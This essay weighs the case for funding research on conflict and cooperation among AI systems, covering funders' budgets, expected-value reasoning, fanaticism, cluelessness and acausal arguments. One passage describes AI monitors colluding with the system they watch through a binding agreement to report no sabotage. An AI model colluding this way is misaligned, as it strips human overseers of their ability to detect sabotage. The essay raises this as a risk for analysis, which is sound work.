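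Their combined spending of about £4.1 million is only a rough guide to the size of the field, because it leaves out researchers paid by universities and AI companies and includes work loosely connected to conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists grants between £10,000 and $500,000, and one of the largest went to a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another.

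In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind and other funders in announcing a fund for related research on large groups of interacting AI agents, with grants of up to $1 million each. The Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists conflict and collusion among the risks. But the fund is for settings where several different actors deploy the agents, so a donor who cares about unipolar uses of conflict research can't rely on it to fund them.

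The Center on Long-Term Risk spends most of its money on people. Its *CLR Budget 2024* gives a median spending estimate of $2.86 million, including $1.59 million for employees and only $0.13 million for computing. Funding this research therefore mainly means giving up the other work these people could have done. Taylor, who led the Center's research for part of 2025, left for Forethought because she expected to do more good by working on other longtermist priorities, according to the Center's *Summer Update 2025* (2025). Donors could also fund other work. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million, partly for work on preventing people from using AI to stage coups, and a donor who expects a single power to dominate might well prefer to fund that.

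The loss to alignment is smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work is itself alignment research. Its staff collaborated on the first paper about emergent misalignment, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since followed up. Outside opinion of the rest of its work is mixed. In a testimonial for the Center's 2023 appeal, Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would endorse the Center more strongly if it spent less effort on "obvious dead-ends". He was still glad that it was attempting the job, since nobody else was.

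Funders can't yet judge the work by its results. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, says the Cooperative AI Foundation's projects typically take years to have a measurable effect, and many are unfinished. Even a finished project could show only that it had changed how today's systems behave, not that it would change how a dominant AI behaves.

### How the work could do harm

Some conflict research could make conflict worse. Clifton points out that AIs better able to commit themselves could make more incompatible commitments. A small improvement in commitment and openness could also encourage threats, even if perfecting both would remove the problem.

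In his threat game, the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it should give in only if it thinks the threatener is more than 50 per cent likely to follow through. Suppose that a fifth of targets never give in. If threateners can commit themselves only well enough to follow through 40 per cent of the time, every target refuses and threateners gain nothing by making threats. If research raises that figure to 60 per cent, the other four-fifths give in. Each threat then gains the threatener 3.76 on average, so threats become common, and threateners carry out 12 of every 100.

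AIs that are better at cooperating may also collude against people. Developers might ask three AI systems to watch a fourth for sabotage. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of cases and their mistakes are independent, only one case in a thousand will get past all three. But if the four systems make a binding agreement to keep quiet, the monitors will report nothing. Proponents of this research acknowledged the danger in 2022 and said an overall assessment should include it, but they did not attempt one.

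The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how its own projects might backfire. In 2025 it examined cases where promoting safe Pareto improvements could undermine them, and for 2026 it planned to work out when it could safely apply its research on bargaining and on personas. That caution is to its credit, but much of the analysis is unpublished, so an outside funder has to rely on the Center's own judgment of how large the dangers are.

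Alignment research can also backfire. DiGiovanni notes that it could give a cruel ruler reliable control over a powerful AI. It could also produce a near miss, an AI that cares about suffering but tries to increase it instead of reducing it. A bug at OpenAI in 2019 caused a harmless error of this kind. A language model that should have learned to avoid badly rated text learned to produce as much of it as possible. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with suffering is less likely to fail in this way. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, although he thinks it could prevent some of them.

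### The benefit as a chain

For an encounter with aliens or distant agents, the expected benefit depends on four quantities:

- the chance that such counterparts exist and that the AI's dealings with them matter;
- the chance that those dealings would end in conflict by default;
- the chance that work done now changes the AI's policy;
- the stakes, *S*, meaning how much is lost if there is a conflict.

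Multiplying the first three gives *P*, the chance that the work changes the outcome. If they are 10 per cent, 10 per cent and one in a million, *P* is 1 in 100 million. Suppose the £4.1 million for a year's research could save 1,000 lives if spent elsewhere. The research would then do more good only if the conflict would be as bad as losing more than 100 billion lives. That is about twelve times the world's present population, but a civilisation that filled many galaxies could have a far larger population. Proponents can therefore concede that each chance is small and still claim a large expected benefit.

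Such estimates are very sensitive to their inputs. If each of the three chances could be ten times higher or lower, *P* could be anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. The stakes needed to justify the spending would range from 100 trillion lives down to 100 million.

Multiplying average chances can also mislead, because the links are not independent. Suppose that half of possible dominant AIs are careful and half are stubborn. The careful ones never start a needless conflict, while the stubborn ones do so 20 per cent of the time. Research has a 2 per cent chance of changing a careful AI's policy and no chance of changing a stubborn one's. The average chance of conflict is then 10 per cent and the average chance of influence is 1 per cent. Multiplying these gives the research a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a conflict, but the true chance is zero, because the research can influence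 only the careful AIs, which would never start a needless conflict anyway.

The real correlation is unlikely to be so extreme, but the case for deferral gives some reason to think it runs in the same direction for research on bargaining. This is less of a problem for training that prevents spite, which doesn't rely on the AI's willingness to learn.

### Which way the effect points

So far the chain has assumed that any change is an improvement. Let *P* now be the chance that the work changes the outcome in either direction. If the change is for the better with probability *q*, and otherwise does equal harm, the expected value is

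*P* × *S* × *q* − *P* × *S* × (1 − *q*) = *P* × *S* × (2*q* − 1).

If *P* is 1 in 100 million and *S* is a trillion lives, the research seems to be worth 10,000 lives, ten times as much as the alternative. The table shows its value when the direction of its effect is uncertain.

| Chance that the change is for the better (*q*) | Share of the apparent value left | Expected value in lives |
|---|---|---|
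| 0.45 | −10% | −1,000 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.51 | 2% | 200 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 8,000 |

If a funder is only 51 per cent confident that the work would help, its expected value is just 2 per cent of its apparent value, and the funder would save more lives with the alternative. To match the alternative, *q* must reach 0.55. If the funder can say only that *q* is between 0.45 and 0.6, the expected value lies between a loss of 1,000 lives and a gain of 2,000, so the funder can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

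Appealing to the size of the universe can make the decision more important, but it doesn't help the funder make it. If *S* were a thousand times greater, the range would run from a loss of a million lives to a gain of two million.

The required chance of success also depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefit. The work would have to be more than two-thirds likely to help if the harm were twice as large as the benefit, but only more than one-third likely if it were half as large.

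These numbers differ between projects. A tool that lets an AI prove it will keep a promise may also let it prove it will carry out a threat, so *q* could be close to one half. It is plausibly much higher for a rule against making irrevocable commitments too early, or for training that avoids rewarding spite, because neither gives anyone a new way to harm others. DiGiovanni suggests that targeted projects are less likely to backfire because they affect only a few factors, which researchers can understand fairly well. But these projects depend on a particular account of how the future will go, which may leave out something crucial. Broad projects, such as encouraging norms against risking immense suffering, depend less on one account but change many more things at once.

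### Whether to count tiny probabilities

Someone who is confident about *q* may still hesitate to give up 1,000 lives for a 1 in 100 million chance of saving a trillion. Expected-value reasoning favors this gamble, and it would favor a gamble at any probability above zero if the stakes were high enough.

Philosophers call this implication fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the ways of avoiding it are worse. Some require people to treat two almost identical probabilities very differently. Others make a choice depend on distant events that it can't affect. If value has a ceiling, for example, the importance of saving a child on Earth may depend on how many happy people live in another galaxy.

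Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the difficulty with a series of trades. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of life and may swap it for one that offers a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. Each later swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000.

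Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh small chances of very large benefits has an unattractive implication. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up a sure benefit for a chance of a large enough one, however small that chance is. On a timid theory, it is sometimes better to pass up a vastly larger benefit than to take a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the case for conflict research merely because it leads to recklessness, since the sceptic's own view will also have odd results. But recklessness is still unattractive, so proponents can't treat it as simple good sense.

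Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, though the theory doesn't determine the right threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the approach in 2019, set his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The illustrative chain, at 1 in 100 million, is negligible by Buffon's standard but well above Monton's.

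The answer also depends on who is choosing. A donor who gives £41 pays for a hundred-thousandth of the field's annual spending, and so has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of changing the outcome. If chances below 1 in 10 billion should be ignored, this donor should ignore the possible benefit. But 100,000 such donors would together fund the whole field, and their combined chance of 1 in 100 million is well above that threshold. If each donor reasons alone, they will all neglect something they would have thought worth doing as a group.

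Petra Kosonen has studied several ways of discounting small chances and argues that discounting doesn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future. It could still rule out some uses of conflict research but not others. Most proponents don't put the chance of a war between rival AIs, or of the rise of a spiteful one, as low as one in a billion. One advocate's "wild guess" was that an s-risk is about a tenth as likely as several AIs rising to power together. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think s-risks very unlikely: there is no direct evidence for them, and most agents have goals other than causing suffering. But he adds that new technology could greatly increase the suffering that powerful agents can cause if they have some reason to, even if they don't want suffering for its own sake.

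The same advocate estimated that work on s-risks is a trillion times as valuable as other work on existential risk, before accounting for probabilities. On that estimate, it would hardly matter if s-risks were ten times, or even a million times, less likely than extinction. An estimate this large decides nearly every comparison before anyone has looked at the evidence, which is a good reason to distrust it.

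Accepting fanaticism doesn't by itself favour conflict research over other projects. A consistent fanatic must also consider any project with a remote chance of an even larger gain, such as speculative physics that might let civilisation survive indefinitely. Conflict research would have to rank above all of these, and its ranking would depend on guesses that nobody can test.

### When nobody can tell which way the effects point

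The uncertainty about *q* is part of a wider problem that the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined in her 2016 article *Cluelessness*. Some unpredictable effects are easy to set aside. For example, helping a stranger across the road may delay a few drivers, change which children they later have, and so alter history. But we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if we help than if we do not, so these possibilities cancel out.

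Greaves was more concerned about cases where there are serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Research on commitment is one such case. The ability to make binding promises could prevent a war between a leader and a laggard, but it could also make extortion profitable. Each of these effects has its own mechanism and likely size, so they don't cancel out as the chance effects of helping a stranger do.

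One could use the midpoint of the range for *q*. For a range of 0.45 to 0.6, that is 0.525, which leaves 5 per cent of the apparent value, or 500 lives in the example. This is positive but half as good as the alternative. Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't favour any one number in the range will object that the midpoint is arbitrary. The midpoint of a range from 0.4 to 0.6 would have given a value of zero.

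DiGiovanni went further in a 2025 series of essays, where he argued that people are unaware of many of the ways their actions could affect the distant future and have only a vague idea of many others. In his view, estimates of an action's total effect should therefore be so imprecise that impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer one strategy over another. His conclusion carries some weight because he contributes to conflict research himself and has little to gain from undermining the usual argument for it.

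DiGiovanni had described a partial answer in his guide to s-risks. Some states of the world last for a very long time once they begin. If a project makes a better lasting state more likely in the near future, its supporters don't have to trace all the later consequences. An AI that locks in its own goals could begin such a state, and preventing spite in that AI looks like a fairly clear improvement. He added that it may still be very hard to tell which lasting states are more prone to s-risks, or to stop a world that began well from drifting towards a bad state.

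A second answer is to put the next generation in a better position to act, since it will know more about the dangers. This also requires some foresight, because knowledge of how AIs make threats could help people who want to make threats.

Cluelessness also counts against the alternatives, since saving 1,000 lives and working on alignment both have unknown effects on the distant future. If no one can assess these effects, a donor might judge by the effects that are easier to see, and would then probably choose global health over both alignment and conflict research. That policy isn't obviously right, because it ignores what could be by far the largest part of the donation's effect. But a funder can't use cluelessness to reject conflict research and then defend alignment work by its benefits over millions of years.

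### If acausal reasoning multiplies the stakes

As a reason to support its work on cooperation, the Center on Long-Term Risk told donors in its 2023 appeal that the acausal effects of our choices could dwarf their causal effects. The appeal didn't make a comparison that this argument needs.

By evidential reasoning, if researchers on Earth study bargaining, similar researchers on many other planets probably do too, and the same is true of alignment. Suppose that, counting only Earth, conflict research is worth 2 and alignment work is worth 4. If each choice has a thousand counterparts, the values become 2,000 and 4,000. Alignment work is still twice as valuable, so the counterparts make it more important to choose well but don't change which choice is better.

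Conflict research overtakes alignment here only if its multiplier is more than twice alignment's. If alignment work gained nothing, conflict research would need a multiplier above 2, and Finnveden's range of 1.5 to 10 for work on how misaligned AIs treat aliens falls on both sides of that threshold. If alignment work became three times as valuable, conflict research would need a multiplier above 6.

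A better argument for unequal multipliers is that distant agents should all pursue a compromise between their values. If so, a project that serves only human values becomes less important relative to one that benefits nearly everybody. For example, if human values have a weight of 10 per cent in the compromise, alignment work worth 4 by human values and nothing by anyone else's is worth 0.4, while conflict research worth 2 by everyone's values is still worth 2.

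However, alignment may be what makes an AI join the compromise. Suppose that an AI's cooperation with distant agents is worth 10 by everyone's values and that a unit of alignment work raises the probability of that cooperation by 20 percentage points. This adds 2 to the value of alignment work, bringing it to 2.4 and putting it ahead again.

The comparison therefore depends on which kind of work does more to produce an AI that cooperates at a distance. If capable AIs adopt evidential reasoning whatever their goals, alignment adds little and research on bargaining may be more valuable. If only an aligned AI would cooperate this way, alignment takes priority. There is hardly any recent evidence on which is true.

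We also can't use acausal reasoning to tell whether the research helps or harms. If research that encourages threats has counterparts on a thousand planets, the harm is a thousand times larger too.

### How values change the result

People who agree on every probability may still disagree about funding because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose a flourishing future has a value of 1, an empty one 0, and one of astronomical suffering −*k*. Suppose also that a unit of alignment work shifts a probability of 10 in a million from an empty future to a flourishing one, while a unit of conflict research shifts 1 in a million from astronomical suffering to an empty future. Conflict research is then better only if *k* is above 10.

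Many classical utilitarians would put *k* near 1 if they expect the worst futures to be about as bad as the best are good, so they should choose alignment. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness should choose conflict research. Philosophers call the view that creating miserable lives is bad but creating happy ones is at best neutral the Asymmetry. People who accept it wouldn't count the happy lives missing from an empty future as a loss, though they could still care about everyone who died when that future came about.

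Negative utilitarians, who try above all to minimise suffering, should favour whichever kind of work prevents more of it, which isn't necessarily conflict research. If alignment lowered the chance of astronomical suffering by 2 in a million, it would be better than conflict research by their values too. They could still prefer conflict research if they share DiGiovanni's doubts about whether alignment reduces s-risks, but those doubts concern alignment's effects rather than values.

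A person who gives suffering no special weight can also favour conflict research because they are pessimistic about the future. If humanity's survival leads to a good future with probability 0.6 and an equally bad one otherwise, preventing extinction has only 20 per cent of the value it would have if a good future were certain. Improving the quality of the future then becomes relatively more attractive. This is the same calculation as for *q*, applied to a rival cause.

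DiGiovanni's case for concentrating on the worst outcomes rests on a similar comparison. If a typical future contains 10 units of suffering and the worst contains 1,000, turning the worst future into a typical one prevents 990 units, while removing all suffering from a typical future prevents 10. If the worst case has a 1 per cent chance and every other future is typical, each change prevents 9.9 units on average. If the two changes are equally difficult, preventing the worst case is therefore the better aim when its chance is above 1 per cent.

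Moral uncertainty can favour reducing s-risks, because many moral views count this as good. Some people would instead put survival first, so that humanity has time to discover what matters. DiGiovanni replies that s-risks would usually arise in futures where humane values no longer guided events, and that this loss would also end the chance to reflect. Settling space too early could also end that chance, because distant civilisations would find it hard to act on any conclusion they reached together.

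A large funder can divide its budget between worldviews so that its spending doesn't all depend on one answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has long taken this approach, as a donor. Suppose that a funder with £10 million gives 10 per cent of it to the view that preventing extreme suffering comes first. Conflict research would then compete for £1 million with other ways of reducing s-risks, and it wouldn't have to be better than alignment work or malaria nets to get funded. That sum would fund a field of this size for almost three months. However large the numbers in the fanatic's argument, they wouldn't change how the funder spends the other £9 million.

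The funder has to judge how large each share should be, and could choose shares that protect projects it already likes. Dividing the money may also waste some of it. DiGiovanni describes one group that lobbies against space exploration to prevent suffering and another that lobbies for it to build a great civilisation. If their efforts cancel out, both would have done better to agree on a plan for exploring space more carefully. A funder that supports both conflict research and alignment could look for a similar compromise, for instance by first funding studies of how training produces spite, which supporters of both fields have reason to want.
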